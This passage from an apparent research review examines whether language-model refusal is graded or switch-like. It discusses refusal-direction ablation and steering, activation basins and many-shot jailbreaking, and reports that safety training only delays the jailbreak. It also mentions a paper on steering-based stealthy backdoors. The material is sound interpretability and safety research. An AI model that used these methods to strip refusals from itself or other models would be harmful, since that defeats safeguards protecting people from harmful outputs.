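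In the two-dimensional example, the harmless mean is (1, 1), the harmful mean is (3, 1) and r is (2, 0). Ablation moves the harmful request from (2.6, 0.5) to (0, 0.5). Resetting the erased component to the harmless mean's value of 1 moves the request to (1, 0.5). Adding half of r then puts it on the boundary, at (2, 0.5), while adding all of r instead puts it at (3, 0.5). The table compares this method with plain steering, for this request and a harmless one at (0.8, 1.4). It lists each horizontal coordinate, with the refusal probability under the thermostat rule in brackets.

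| Strength s | Plain steering, harmful request | Plain steering, harmless request | Corrected steering, either request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 (0.92) | 0.8 (0.01) | 1 (0.02) |
| 0.5 | 3.6 (0.998) | 1.8 (0.31) | 2 (0.50) |
| 1 | 4.6 (above 0.999) | 2.8 (0.96) | 3 (0.98) |

Marshall and colleagues call a steering method standardized if its strength alone determines how much the model refuses, so that the model refuses every prompt at strength 1 and no prompt at strength 0. Corrected steering is standardized in this example because refusal depends only on the horizontal coordinate.

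The choice of zero can change an experiment's result. If the harmless mean were at −3 and the harmful mean at −1, ablation would move every request past the harmful mean to 0 and increase refusal. This may explain why refusals rose when Reblitz-Richardson erased the direction from OLMo-3 at one layer. If the means were at 11 and 13, ablation would move a typical harmless request 11 units, more than five times the distance between the means, perhaps producing activations that later layers don't normally receive. Something similar seems to have happened in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network with a different design from the other models here. Ablation made it produce gibberish, while the corrected formula left its text coherent.

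Marshall and colleagues tested the method on ten open models and used Llama 3 70B to classify each reply as a refusal or not. In Llama 3 8B, corrected steering brought the curves for harmful and harmless prompts closer together than plain steering did, but the two curves nearly met only at strengths slightly below 0 and slightly above 1.

Marshall and colleagues edited all tokens at the output of one layer, so every activation left that layer with the same projection. If the later layers had used only this projection, the two curves would have coincided. A gap remained, so some information about the prompt must have reached the later layers along other directions and affected refusal. The researchers suggest that their vectors may be flawed or that ablation may not fully erase the concept. In preliminary tests, a more sophisticated erasure method did not close the gap and often widened it.

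### Projections and refusal confidence

A graded quantity should also track how strongly the model refuses without intervention. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) gave each prompt a refusal confidence score from −1 (clear answer) to 1 (clear refusal). They generated five answers per prompt, had GPT-OSS-20B judge each one, and gave more weight to answers to which the model assigned a higher probability. This let them count evasive replies that contain no stock refusal phrase, such as those that recite government positions.

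The study mainly used Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, an open reasoning model with 80 billion parameters, much larger than most models in this field. Its refusal direction was a variant of difference-in-means that gives less weight to directions along which answered prompts vary a lot. At the best layer, the projection onto this refusal direction had a linear correlation of 0.835 with refusal confidence. Prompts with scores near zero lay between the refused and the answered ones.

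A graded signal would produce this correlation, but so could two separate clusters. Suppose half the prompts score exactly 1 and the other half exactly −1, so that projection and score are unrelated within each half. If the average projections of the two halves are about three standard deviations apart, the correlation is still about 0.83. A correlation within the refused prompts alone would be better evidence of a graded signal.

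The intermediate scores are also hard to interpret. García-Ferrero and colleagues used greedy decoding, so the five answers to a prompt should have been nearly identical. An intermediate score therefore probably means the judge found the answer ambiguous. It doesn't show that the model would refuse the prompt on some attempts and answer it on others. The sensitive prompts were mostly about Chinese politics, and refusals of dangerous requests may behave differently.

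In a smaller dataset of only China-related questions, the researchers describe two distinct groups of prompts with few in between. A sharp threshold would produce this pattern, but so would the choice of prompts, because the dataset combined clearly sensitive questions with ordinary ones.

They also steered the model toward refusal. Without steering, it refused 25 per cent of questions about world politics. One steering strength raised this to nearly 50 per cent with little effect on general requests, and another raised it to 72 per cent with modest side effects. Political refusals came close to 100 per cent only when the steering also made the model refuse most general requests. So the refusal rate can take intermediate values, at least when averaged over many questions.

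### Refusal that reverses as steering grows

On all three hypotheses, a stronger push should never undo the effect of a weaker one. Some measurements contradict this. In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*, Peng, Deng and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B along concept directions that lower an internal refusal score. For some concepts, the average score fell at first, then flattened or rose again as the steering got stronger. The researchers suggest that strong steering may push activations outside their usual range.

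This is evidence against the rule that more steering always means less refusal, but not direct evidence against a graded refusal direction. Peng and colleagues steered along the directions of other concepts, whose effect on refusal could change as the steering gets stronger. They also measured the score of a linear probe on the last layer, which could rise again without the model refusing more often.

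Steering more strongly toward refusal can also lower the refusal rate. Joad and colleagues describe refusal as rising steadily when they steered with sparse-autoencoder features, but in some of their Llama results it falls at the highest strengths. With features for incomplete questions, refusal of harmful requests dropped from 97 to 92 to 77 per cent over three increasing strengths.

A falling count of refusals need not mean that the model has started to comply. Some experimenters count a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase, as He, Wang and colleagues (2026) did when they steered Qwen3 models toward refusal in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. A model that produces gibberish rarely produces such a phrase. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain how this can happen in a simplified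 model. Each unit of steering changes a token's score by a fixed amount, which differs between tokens. Call this amount k. As strength grows, a token's probability p changes at the rate

p × (k − average k)

where the average weights each token by its current probability. Tokens with a high k gain probability, which raises the average. Sooner or later the average overtakes every token except the one with the highest k, and the others begin to lose probability.

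Suppose the model can begin its reply with an answer, a stock refusal or a stray comma. Their starting scores are 4, 0 and −4, and each unit of steering adds 0, 2 and 3 respectively. The probability of the refusal is 0.02 without steering, rises to 0.47 at a strength of 2 and 0.67 at 3, then falls to 0.50 at 4 and 0.12 at 6. At a strength of 6, the comma has a probability of 0.88 and the answer almost none, so refusal has fallen without any return to compliance.

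Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same rise and fall for most of the leading tokens they tracked in real models. In their theory, the total probability of all of a concept's tokens follows an S-shaped curve instead. When they steered models toward traits such as joy, the total mostly followed this curve, with exceptions where punctuation dominated the output.

Most published results come from the range of strengths before any reversal. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026), which studies behaviours other than refusal, reports using the largest strength at which performance was still increasing. This rule makes sense for steering a model, but experiments that follow it can't show whether the effect reverses at higher strengths.

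### Sharp changes inside a smooth average

The average can rise smoothly with intervention strength even when the response to each request changes abruptly. If these changes happen at different strengths, the average climbs in steps, as in the earlier example of ten requests, and with hundreds of requests the steps are too small to see. The steepness of the curve then depends on how widely those strengths are spread, not on how abruptly the response to any one request changes.

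The curves from Joad and colleagues have this problem because they average over 100 requests, with one reply to each. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) also uses an average, defining a threshold as the strength at which steering a feature raises the refusal rate over 100 prompts by ten percentage points. At that strength, ten prompts might have switched completely from compliance to refusal, or all 100 might have become ten points more likely to draw a refusal.

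Corrected steering should reduce the problem, since it gives all requests the same projection. If refusal depended only on that projection, every request would switch at the same strength, and the average curve would be as sharp as the individual ones. The gap that Marshall and colleagues found between harmful and harmless prompts shows that requests still switch at somewhat different strengths.

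Sampling many replies to each request can show whether a model switches from answering to refusing abruptly or gradually as the intervention gets stronger. Suppose the model switches abruptly on three requests, at strengths of 1, 2 and 3, and an experimenter samples 30 replies to each at a strength of 2.5. The model refuses the first two requests all 30 times and never refuses the third. If it instead responded gradually and in the same way to all three, it might refuse each one 20 times. The average refusal rate is 67 per cent in both cases, but a request with an expected count of 20 refusals would almost never produce 30 or 0 by chance. The experimenter would need to sample the replies at random, because greedy decoding gives the same reply each time.

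The tested strengths must also be close together, or a steep but gradual change in behavior will look like a sudden jump. Closer spacing can reveal that the change is gradual, but it can't rule out a gradual change too steep for the spacing to detect.

No published study appears to have done this for refusal. Taimeskhanov and colleagues came closest. They drew 32 samples for each of 12 prompts at every strength, but they steered toward traits and topics instead of refusal, and their curves average over the prompts. The experiment would take little compute for models that answer without a chain of thought. The experimenter could run the model once per strength and compute the log-odds of refusal for one request from the exact probabilities of the reply's first token. For reasoning models, the experimenter would have to sample complete replies, because the outcome can depend on the chain of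 thought.

Such a curve would show whether the response to an individual request changes steadily with the strength of the intervention, as the dimmer hypothesis predicts, or within a narrow range of strengths. The log-odds could also help tell a thermostat from a switch, because they should level off inside a basin.

However, levelling off at extreme strengths would not be evidence of a basin, because the log-odds would level off there in a purely graded model too. Language models rescale activations to a standard size at several points, including just before they compute the next token. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that as the added vector grows, it outweighs the rest of the activation, and the next-token probabilities approach fixed values that don't depend on the prompt. Evidence of a basin would have to come from strengths that keep activations within their normal range.

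### Partial and hedged answers

Some replies mix refusal with an answer, and the dimmer hypothesis predicts such replies at intermediate strengths. Most dose-response curves can't show them, because the classifier labels every reply as either a refusal or an answer. Joad and colleagues checked one such classifier, WildGuard, by having three of their team label replies to the 450 XSTest prompts by hand. The three disagreed with one another on about 11 per cent of the replies. In one disputed reply, the model said that as an AI it couldn't give specific advice on killing bed bugs, then offered general information. WildGuard labelled replies like this as refusals.

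Some of the disputed replies lie between refusing and answering, but others do not. In one of these others, a user asked where to take a friend for dinner, and the model asked what food the friend liked. In another, the model objected to the premise of a question that compared black olives with men. Neither reply is a weaker safety refusal, so a three-point scale from refusal to compliance would also misplace them.

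Only one example directly supports a middle state between refusal and compliance as steering strength increases. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) reports a request that the model refused without steering, answered with heavy hedging under moderate steering, and answered plainly under stronger steering. One example can't show how common hedged replies are, or whether hedging is a stable state or just part of the transition. If hedging is stable, hedged replies to a given request should remain common over a wide range of strengths, rather than appear only in the narrow range where refusal and compliance are about equally likely, as they should if hedging is part of the transition.

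Mixed replies could also depend on more than one direction. *ALTSTEER* (2026) uses one vector for refusal and another for constructive alternatives to produce replies that begin by declining and then offer constructive help. The refusal vector falls to half its starting strength a quarter of the way through the maximum reply length and to zero at the end, while the other vector doubles in strength over the same period. In this design, a mixed reply comes from a change over time and a second direction, instead of a fixed midpoint on the refusal axis. The second vector may not be necessary, though, since a refusal vector that fades out might produce a similar shift by itself.

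## Mapping the space between refusal and compliance

A dose-response curve shows how the model replies after each change to its activations, but not how later layers transform that change. An experimenter can test the switch hypothesis more directly by changing an activation at an early layer and measuring how much of the change remains at a late one.

### Flat stretches and sudden jumps

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, ran ten-token extracts of web text through GPT-2 small. At an early layer, they rotated the last token's activation towards random directions while keeping its length fixed. The model's next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. This is a large disturbance, which leaves only 77 per cent of the activation's original component and adds a new one 64 per cent as long as the original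 activation. The researchers call this range of little change an activation plateau. The plateau disappeared when they started from a random vector instead of a real activation.

They also warn that there may be a trivial explanation, such as GPT-2 behaving oddly on vectors unlike any it normally produces. The same report found that activations are more sensitive to pushes towards other real activations than to random pushes. Heimersheim lost some confidence in this result after *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) introduced a better baseline.

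In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) looked for a second plateau and a boundary between the two, since a plateau around one activation doesn't show that either exists. They moved in a straight line from one real activation to another. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word and recorded that word's activation after the first layer, A for one prompt and B for the other. They then inserted A + α(B − A) for 50 values of α between 0 and 1 and measured how far the final activation moved.

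In Qwen2-0.5B, the way the output changed depended on the pair of prompts. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training, while the output of untrained models changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

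It isn't obvious which pattern refusal should follow. Like the first pair, a harmful and a harmless request call for very different replies. But researchers usually compare the requests' activations at a template token that is the same for both, so the activations differ only because of the earlier context.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, traced the jump through GPT-2 Large. It sharpened gradually as each layer moved the intermediate points closer to one end or the other. They then fixed the outputs of parts of the network at their average over all the intermediate points. Fixing the attention outputs made little difference, but fixing the MLP outputs removed the plateaus completely. Some pairs of prompts showed no plateau even without this intervention.

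This resembles the invented rule in which every layer pushes activations away from a boundary and towards one of two resting points. But later layers can also shrink disturbances without creating two regions. If every layer halved an activation's distance from a single fixed point, all disturbances would fade, along with the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

Some of the damping in language models may be of this uniform kind. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that the projection onto an injected vector decayed exponentially over the following layers, so each layer removed about the same fraction of what remained. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that each layer's contribution to the residual stream partly reverses the previous layer's in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2. The two contributions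 have an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, and the correction grows roughly in proportion to the size of the previous layer's contribution. The researchers suggest that this helps explain why steering needs large strengths. The reversal can't fully explain plateaus, though, because GPT-2 has plateaus without it.

### Less protection along meaningful directions

Models probably represent more features than their activations have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles, so each active feature also produces faint readings on others. In theory, a model that computes with such features has to suppress the faint readings while still responding to strong ones. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* by comparing the effects of pushing activations along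 single feature directions and along mixtures of two.

They rotated activations at layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B and recorded the angle at which the activation near the end of the model had moved by a set amount. Let a and b be the sizes of the push along two directions, each divided by the size that is enough on its own. The researchers fitted the combinations that were just enough with the curve

aᵖ + bᵖ = 1

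If p is 2, only the overall size of the push matters. If p is larger, a mixture has to be bigger than a push along either direction alone. The median p was 2.30 for difference-in-means directions for 33 concepts and 2.02 for random directions. The result for concept directions also held in five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B.

The effect is small, since at p = 2.3 an even mixture has to be only about 5 per cent larger than a push along one direction. The true figure may be higher, because directions estimated from prompts only approximate the ones the model uses. In a toy network whose features the researchers knew exactly, p was 3 to 3.4, but it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when they tilted the directions to a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true ones. Even at p = 3.4, the mixture has to be about 15 per cent larger.

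Refusal was one of the 33 concepts, but the researchers report results only for the whole group. If refusal behaves like the rest, a test with random noise would overstate how stable a model's refusals are. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim add that plateaus might reflect broad basins of attraction rather than error correction. Finlayson and colleagues set out to map these basins.

### Circles, speed and barriers

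Finlayson and colleagues start with an activation x and a direction u of length one, at right angles to x. They draw a circle around the origin that passes through x and sets off along u:

γ(θ) = |x| (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

Here |x| is the length of x, x̂ is x divided by that length, and θ is the angle travelled from x. Every vector on the circle has the same length as x, so differences in length can't affect the comparison. An earlier attempt used straight lines, but those reach very long vectors that some models hardly alter.

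They then pass every point of the circle through a block of one or more layers, f, which produces a new closed curve, η(θ) = f(γ(θ)). Its speed, |dη/dθ|, is the distance the output moves per unit of angle. The layers spread neighbouring points apart where the speed is high and keep them close together where it is low. A basin is a stretch of the circle around a low point in the speed, and a barrier is the peak in speed between two basins.

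In the invented example, each layer replaces the distance u from the boundary with u + ½u(1 − u²). The speed along that line is 1.5(1 − u²), which is 0 at the two resting points and 1.5 at the boundary. Three layers together raise the peak to about 3.4. If the layers only shifted every point by the same amount, the speed would be the same everywhere and there would be no barrier.

In their main test, Finlayson and colleagues used circles that each passed through a pair of activations. Some pairs were natural, taken from random tokens in ordinary documents, and others were synthetic. They made one kind of synthetic activation by shuffling each entry's values across natural activations, and another by drawing random vectors with the same averages and correlations as natural ones. Both kinds resemble natural activations in summary statistics. After several layers, a barrier usually separated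 the two activations in a natural pair, while those in a synthetic pair usually shared one basin.

Barrier height alone was enough to tell natural pairs from synthetic ones. When one pair of each kind was chosen at random, the natural pair had the higher barrier 94 to over 99 per cent of the time, depending on the model (Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B or Qwen 3 8B) and the kind of synthetic activation. A single layer showed no such difference, which fits the gradual sharpening in GPT-2 Large. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) had already found that synthetic activations lack the plateaus of real ones.

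This is good evidence that layers treat the neighbourhood of natural activations differently, but weaker evidence that they pull activations back. Finlayson and colleagues define a basin by low speed relative to its surroundings, which a threshold can produce without pulling activations back. Suppose a block leaves the horizontal coordinate unchanged but adds a smooth step to the vertical one. The step rises from 0 to 1 as the horizontal coordinate crosses the boundary at 2, with a maximum slope of 3. The speed along the horizontal axis is √(1 + slope²), which is about 1 on both sides and 3.2 at the boundary. The plot has two basins and a barrier, yet a disturbance of 0.1 along the axis is still 0.1 after the block. The thermostat hypothesis would therefore also predict a barrier if the sharp threshold lies inside the block.

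Other measurements in the same study suggest that Llama's layers do correct unnatural activations by moving them into more typical regions. When the researchers inserted synthetic activations, these at first grew or shrank at unusual rates, but over the following layers their growth approached that of natural activations. The measurements don't show whether the layers also move a weak refusal towards a firm one.

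*Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics* (2026) searched small GPT-2 and Pythia models for directions that a simplified model of the layers' updates would not turn. Of 111 candidates, only 9 attracted nearby activations from all sides, while 91 were saddles, which attract along some directions and repel along others. The word "attracting" therefore calls for caution, because a plot along one or two directions can make a saddle look like a basin.

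### Refusing and answering in Llama 3 8B Instruct

Finlayson and colleagues computed a difference-in-means vector for refusal in Llama 3 8B Instruct, at the token that ends the user's message. They then mapped the space around each token of the model's replies to two requests, one about why the sky is blue and one about poisoning someone. Each map plots the refusal direction vertically and a random direction horizontally, and colour shows how much the layers stretch each area.

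In the reply about the sky, each token's activation lay in a basin, and many maps showed a second, shallower basin further along the refusal direction. In the refusal, the activations lay in deep basins on the refusal side, and many maps also showed a shallow basin on the compliance side.

The researchers gave the model the harmless question again and steered only the first token of the reply. They chose the strength that brought the activation to the lowest speed in the refusal basin. Experimenters usually steer less strongly than this when they steer every token. The model refused to explain why the sky is blue. Most maps of the later tokens showed more than one basin, and the activations tended to lie in the upper ones, although the researchers had not steered those tokens.

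Steering at one position can therefore turn a whole reply into a refusal, at least for this request. The later tokens are weaker evidence for a stable state, because the opening of the refusal was already in the text when the model generated them. The effect of steering also doesn't always last through a reply. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports 146 replies in which Llama-3.3-70B, steered off topic, interrupted itself with words such as "Wait, that's not right" and returned to the question.

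The maps also don't show whether the model's behaviour changes at the boundary between basins. To check this, the researchers would need to place the activation just short of the barrier and then just past it, and compare the replies. They report moving it to only one point, deep in the refusal basin. A large enough push along the refusal direction would also cause a refusal under the dimmer or thermostat hypothesis.

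Finlayson and colleagues found a barrier between natural activations for most random pairs of tokens, so such barriers are not specific to refusal. The sky reply and the refusal contain different words, so some separation between them would be expected anyway. A better comparison would use the same token in the same position before a refusal and before an answer. Finlayson and colleagues expect more complicated results for activations of one token in slightly different contexts, as at the end of a chat template.

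All of this is based on one model and two requests. The paper presents the refusal case as an illustration, and the statistics it reports come from a different task.

### A larger test, on languages

That task was steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese, where the script of a single token usually shows whether the steering worked. Maps along the language directions had separate basins for English, Chinese and Greek. When the researchers moved activations along the English–Chinese direction, the model's most probable next token was English in the first basin and Chinese in the second, a link between barrier and behaviour that the refusal case lacks.

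They then tested whether aiming for a basin improves steering. Their adaptive method chooses a strength for each activation that moves it to the point of lowest speed in the neighbouring basin. They compared this method with three alternatives: adding the plain difference between the average English and Chinese activations, using a fixed strength tuned on 1,000 tokens, and using the best possible strength for each token, found by checking the output. The table gives the share of most probable next tokens in each language, over 10,000 tokens of English Wikipedia and 10,000 of other web text. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to neither language.

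| Steering strength | Non-Chinese, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese, web | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 17.2% | 18.7% | 59.2% | 58.6% |
| Tuned, fixed | 11.2% | 8.2% | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| Adaptive | 10.6% | 6.6% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Best for each token | 4.4% | 3.9% | 79.1% | 82.4% |

On web text, the adaptive method closed more than a third of the gap in non-Chinese tokens between the tuned fixed strength and the best possible strength. On Wikipedia, where the researchers had tuned the fixed strength, it closed about a tenth. The gains are statistically significant, and the larger gain on unfamiliar text counts in the method's favor.

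But both competing methods add the same vector to every activation, so the comparison doesn't show how much basins help beyond adjusting the strength for each activation. Marshall and colleagues' corrected steering also adjusts the strength this way, and it needs only the average projections of the two groups. If it did as well on this task, basins would explain less of the result.

A result on languages may not carry over to refusal. In *Hallucination Basins*, Cherukuri and Varshney (2026) studied the false statements that models produce fluently, and found that the separation between basins depended strongly on the task. The basins were more clearly separated for short factual questions, and often overlapped for summaries and common misconceptions. Language is probably an easy case because nearly every word belongs to one language or another, whereas a hedged answer to a borderline request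 is not clearly either refusal or compliance.

### How basins and a graded direction can coexist

A direction describes where an activation is, and a basin describes what the layers do to activations in that area. A model can have both. The invented rule shows how a graded quantity at one layer can become close to all-or-nothing a few layers later:

| Starting position | After 3 layers | After 8 layers |
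|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.6 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| 1.9 | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| 2.1 | 2.33 | 3.00 |
| 2.4 | 2.92 | 3.00 |
| 2.8 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

An experimenter would find a graded signal when reading the projection at the start and two clusters when reading it eight layers later. Steering at the start would still work, because adding enough of the vector pushes the projection past the threshold of 2. The smooth average curves in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* are also compatible with this, if different requests cross the threshold at different steering strengths.

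If refusal works this way, steering at an early layer should give each request a sharper response than steering at a late layer, because more layers remain to separate the two sides. Shinkle and Heimersheim found this pattern for plateaus in GPT-2 Large. The available evidence for refusal weighs slightly against it, since the curves that Joad and colleagues measured in Gemma 2 9B hardly changed shape when they steered at a deeper layer. However, those curves average over requests, and Gemma was the model family in which Janiak and colleagues did not see clear regions.

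*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) describes activation space as a collection of regions, each with its own directions of variation. Activations within one refusal region could then differ by degrees, for instance in how firmly the model declines or which reason it gives, with a sharper boundary between that region and compliance. The directions of variation within the region may differ from those that lead to compliance.

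### Measuring the depth of a refusal basin

In the maps of Llama 3 8B Instruct, the deep basin was on the refusal side when the model was refusing and on the compliance side when it was answering. Natural activations generally lie in low-speed regions whatever the model is doing, so some of the basin's depth probably comes from the activations being natural rather than from refusal.

A fairer measure would compare how hard it is to leave each side. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) made a similar comparison for true and false answers. Intervening at a single step turned a correct answer into a false one 87.5 per cent of the time, but turning a false answer into a correct one took intervention over several steps. The basins in that study partly reflect the words already written, so they differ from basins within one pass through the layers, but the design would also work for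 refusal.

An experimenter could take many refused and answered requests and find the smallest push along the refusal direction that reverses each outcome. Applying the push at the last template token would prevent the reply's own words from influencing the result. Finlayson and colleagues moved an activation from answering to refusal but did not report moving one from refusal to answering. The unreported direction matters more for safety, because a model that is easy to push into refusing can be just as easy to push out of it.

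The size of the smallest push that moves a request's activations across the boundary between refusal and compliance would measure how far the request lies from that boundary. To test whether the layers also correct disturbances, the experimenter would apply smaller pushes and compare how much of each remains at later layers with how much remains when the same push is applied to activations near the boundary.

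The layers' corrections can also work against refusal. In the table above, a harmful request that starts at 1.9, barely on the wrong side, moves after eight layers to 1.00, the typical position of a harmless request. If layers correct small errors inside the refusal region, the same mechanism would make it harder for a misplaced request to return to that region.

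## Filling the context with examples

Researchers can also move a model from refusal to compliance by changing the text before the request, without directly editing the model's activations. In many-shot prompting, the experimenter fills the context (everything the model reads before it replies) with example dialogues in which an assistant behaves a certain way, then adds the real question. The number of examples controls the size of the effect, much like steering strength. The method requires no access to weights, so it also works on commercial models.

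### From one example to two hundred

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, wrote long series of invented dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful requests, and measured how models responded to a new harmful request at the end. Most of their tests used Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023. To label the replies, they prompted Claude 2.0 itself as a classifier, which agreed with human labels about 98 per cent of the time. The table gives the share of harmful replies for four categories of request:

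| Examples | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The rates barely change over the first eight examples, then climb quickly. This table alone doesn't establish that refusal persists up to some number of examples and then fails, because the chance of a harmful reply could grow a great deal before any appeared. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 1/256, so 0.4 per cent probably represents a single reply. A count this coarse can't distinguish a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harmful reply from a one-in-a-million chance.

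### A power law in the likelihood

Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that a model assigns to a particular harmful answer. They reported it as a negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability. It is 0 for a certain answer, 0.69 for an even chance and 4.6 for a chance of 1 per cent. Averaged over many requests, it followed a power law:

negative log-likelihood = C·n^(−α) + K

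Here n is the number of examples, C sets the height of the curve, α sets how fast it falls, and K is its floor. If K is zero, each doubling of n shrinks the negative log-likelihood by the same proportion, and the curve is a straight line with slope −α when both axes are logarithmic.

This smooth decline produces an S-shaped curve in probability. The first two columns of results below show an invented case with C = 8, α = ½ and K = 0. The other two show the probability after doubling only C and after halving only α.

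| Examples | Negative log-likelihood | Probability | Probability with C doubled | Probability with α halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.02 | below 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 64 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 256 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 1,024 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.24 |

The negative log-likelihood halves with every fourfold increase in examples, from the start. Plotted against the number of examples on a logarithmic axis, the probability stays near zero, rises most steeply when it is around 0.37, and then flattens. A count of harmful replies would therefore show a sudden onset even though the negative log-likelihood falls steadily.

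The power law held for Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. The test used yes-or-no questions about personality traits such as psychopathy, where the harmful answer is a single word. With around 128 examples, all five models gave the harmful answer nearly every time.

For harmful requests, the measured answer was a whole passage, and its negative log-likelihood was several hundred. Even a model certain to comply would assign a tiny probability to one exact wording. Some of the improvement with more examples must therefore come from the model learning the style and format of the example answers, which has little to do with whether it refuses.

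### The same law on harmless tasks

Anil and colleagues also found power laws on six ordinary question-answering datasets, including trivia, logic puzzles and common-sense questions, using the base model from which Anthropic trained Claude 2.0. Language models generally get better at a task when the context contains examples of it, an ability called in-context learning. The researchers suggest that harmful examples work through the same ability. If so, it would be hard to block the effect without making the model worse at learning from useful examples.

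They also offer a simplified mechanism that would produce a power law for any task. Suppose one attention head reads a summary vector from each example and passes their average to the later layers. As the number of examples n grows, the average settles towards a fixed value and its variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n. As an illustration, let each summary be the number 1 or 3 with equal chance, and let the later layers square the average. The expected output is 4 + 1/n, which is 5 for one example, 4.25 for four and 4.06 for sixteen. Its distance from the limit of 4 is 1/n, a power law with α = 1.

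This mechanism can't be the full explanation, because it gives α = 1 for every model. In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had a larger α, meaning they learned faster from the examples. The paper leaves testing the mechanism in real models to future work.

### What safety training changed

Anil and colleagues tracked the power law through the two usual stages of safety training. In supervised learning the model imitates good replies, and in reinforcement learning it is rewarded for replies that a separate model rates highly. Both stages raised C and left α roughly unchanged. The model became less likely to give a harmful answer when the prompt contained few examples, but each doubling of the examples still helped the attack by about the same proportion.

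They then trained against the attack directly, using prompts that contained up to ten harmful examples and ended with a good reply. The tests used up to thirty examples. Supervised learning on these prompts again raised the curve without flattening it, and so did reinforcement learning on a smaller version of Claude 2.0. Neither method changed the floor K much. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, concludes that this kind of training "merely delayed the jailbreak".

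The delay can be long. Multiplying C by some factor multiplies the number of examples needed by that factor to the power 1/α. In the table above, α is ½, so doubling C quadruples the number needed, and 64 examples achieve only what 16 did before. If α were ¼, doubling C would multiply the number needed by 16. This might be enough to protect a model with a limited context. But Anil and colleagues found that combining the examples with another type of attack lowers the curve again, which undoes some of the delay.

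The claim that α didn't change is less certain than the claim that the attack still works. The curves for safety training used whole answers, and there is no obvious reason safety training would stop a model from picking up the style of its examples, so the steady α might partly reflect this learning of style. Reinforcement learning can also make a model's probabilities more extreme overall, but adjusting for this accounted for only a small part of the rise in C.

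Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, reached a similar conclusion with a different formula. They treated the model as estimating which task the examples came from. Each task starts with a prior probability, which the examples update by Bayes' theorem. They fitted this formula to the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The chat version had a lower prior for unsafe behaviour, but with enough examples the estimated probability of the unsafe task approached its maximum in both versions.

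The formula is not firmly established. Across seven chat models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, it fitted about as well as a power law and two other curves, and Arora and colleagues say they have not proved that language models are Bayesian learners. In small models they trained from scratch, light fine-tuning mostly changed the priors, while heavier fine-tuning also weakened the model's grasp of the discouraged tasks. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before examples stopped bringing those tasks back. So the amount of safety training, and not only its type, may explain why α did not change.

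### Consequences for a stable refusal region

Safety training seems to have moved harmful requests further from the boundary between refusal and compliance, but adding examples still brought them closer to it. This fits a thermostat better than a switch with a deep basin, where the first few examples should barely affect the likelihood of a harmful answer.

There are two reasons for caution. One is that the likelihoods do start out somewhat flat in some of the data. For the one-word personality answers, Anil and colleagues got a better fit from a modified law:

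negative log-likelihood = C·(1 + n/n₀)^(−α) + K

The modified law is nearly constant when n is much smaller than n₀. A basin could cause this flat start, but so could a model that gives the response a nonzero probability with no examples in the context, because the unmodified law gives an infinite negative log-likelihood at n = 0, which means zero probability.

The other reason is that the examples remain in the context, and the model can draw on all of them at every later token. They act like a steady push on a ball in a valley. The ball would roll back after a brief tap, but a steady push holds it off centre and, if strong enough, takes it over the edge. Many-shot prompting therefore measures how strong a sustained influence must be to change the model's behaviour, not whether the layers correct small errors in the activations.

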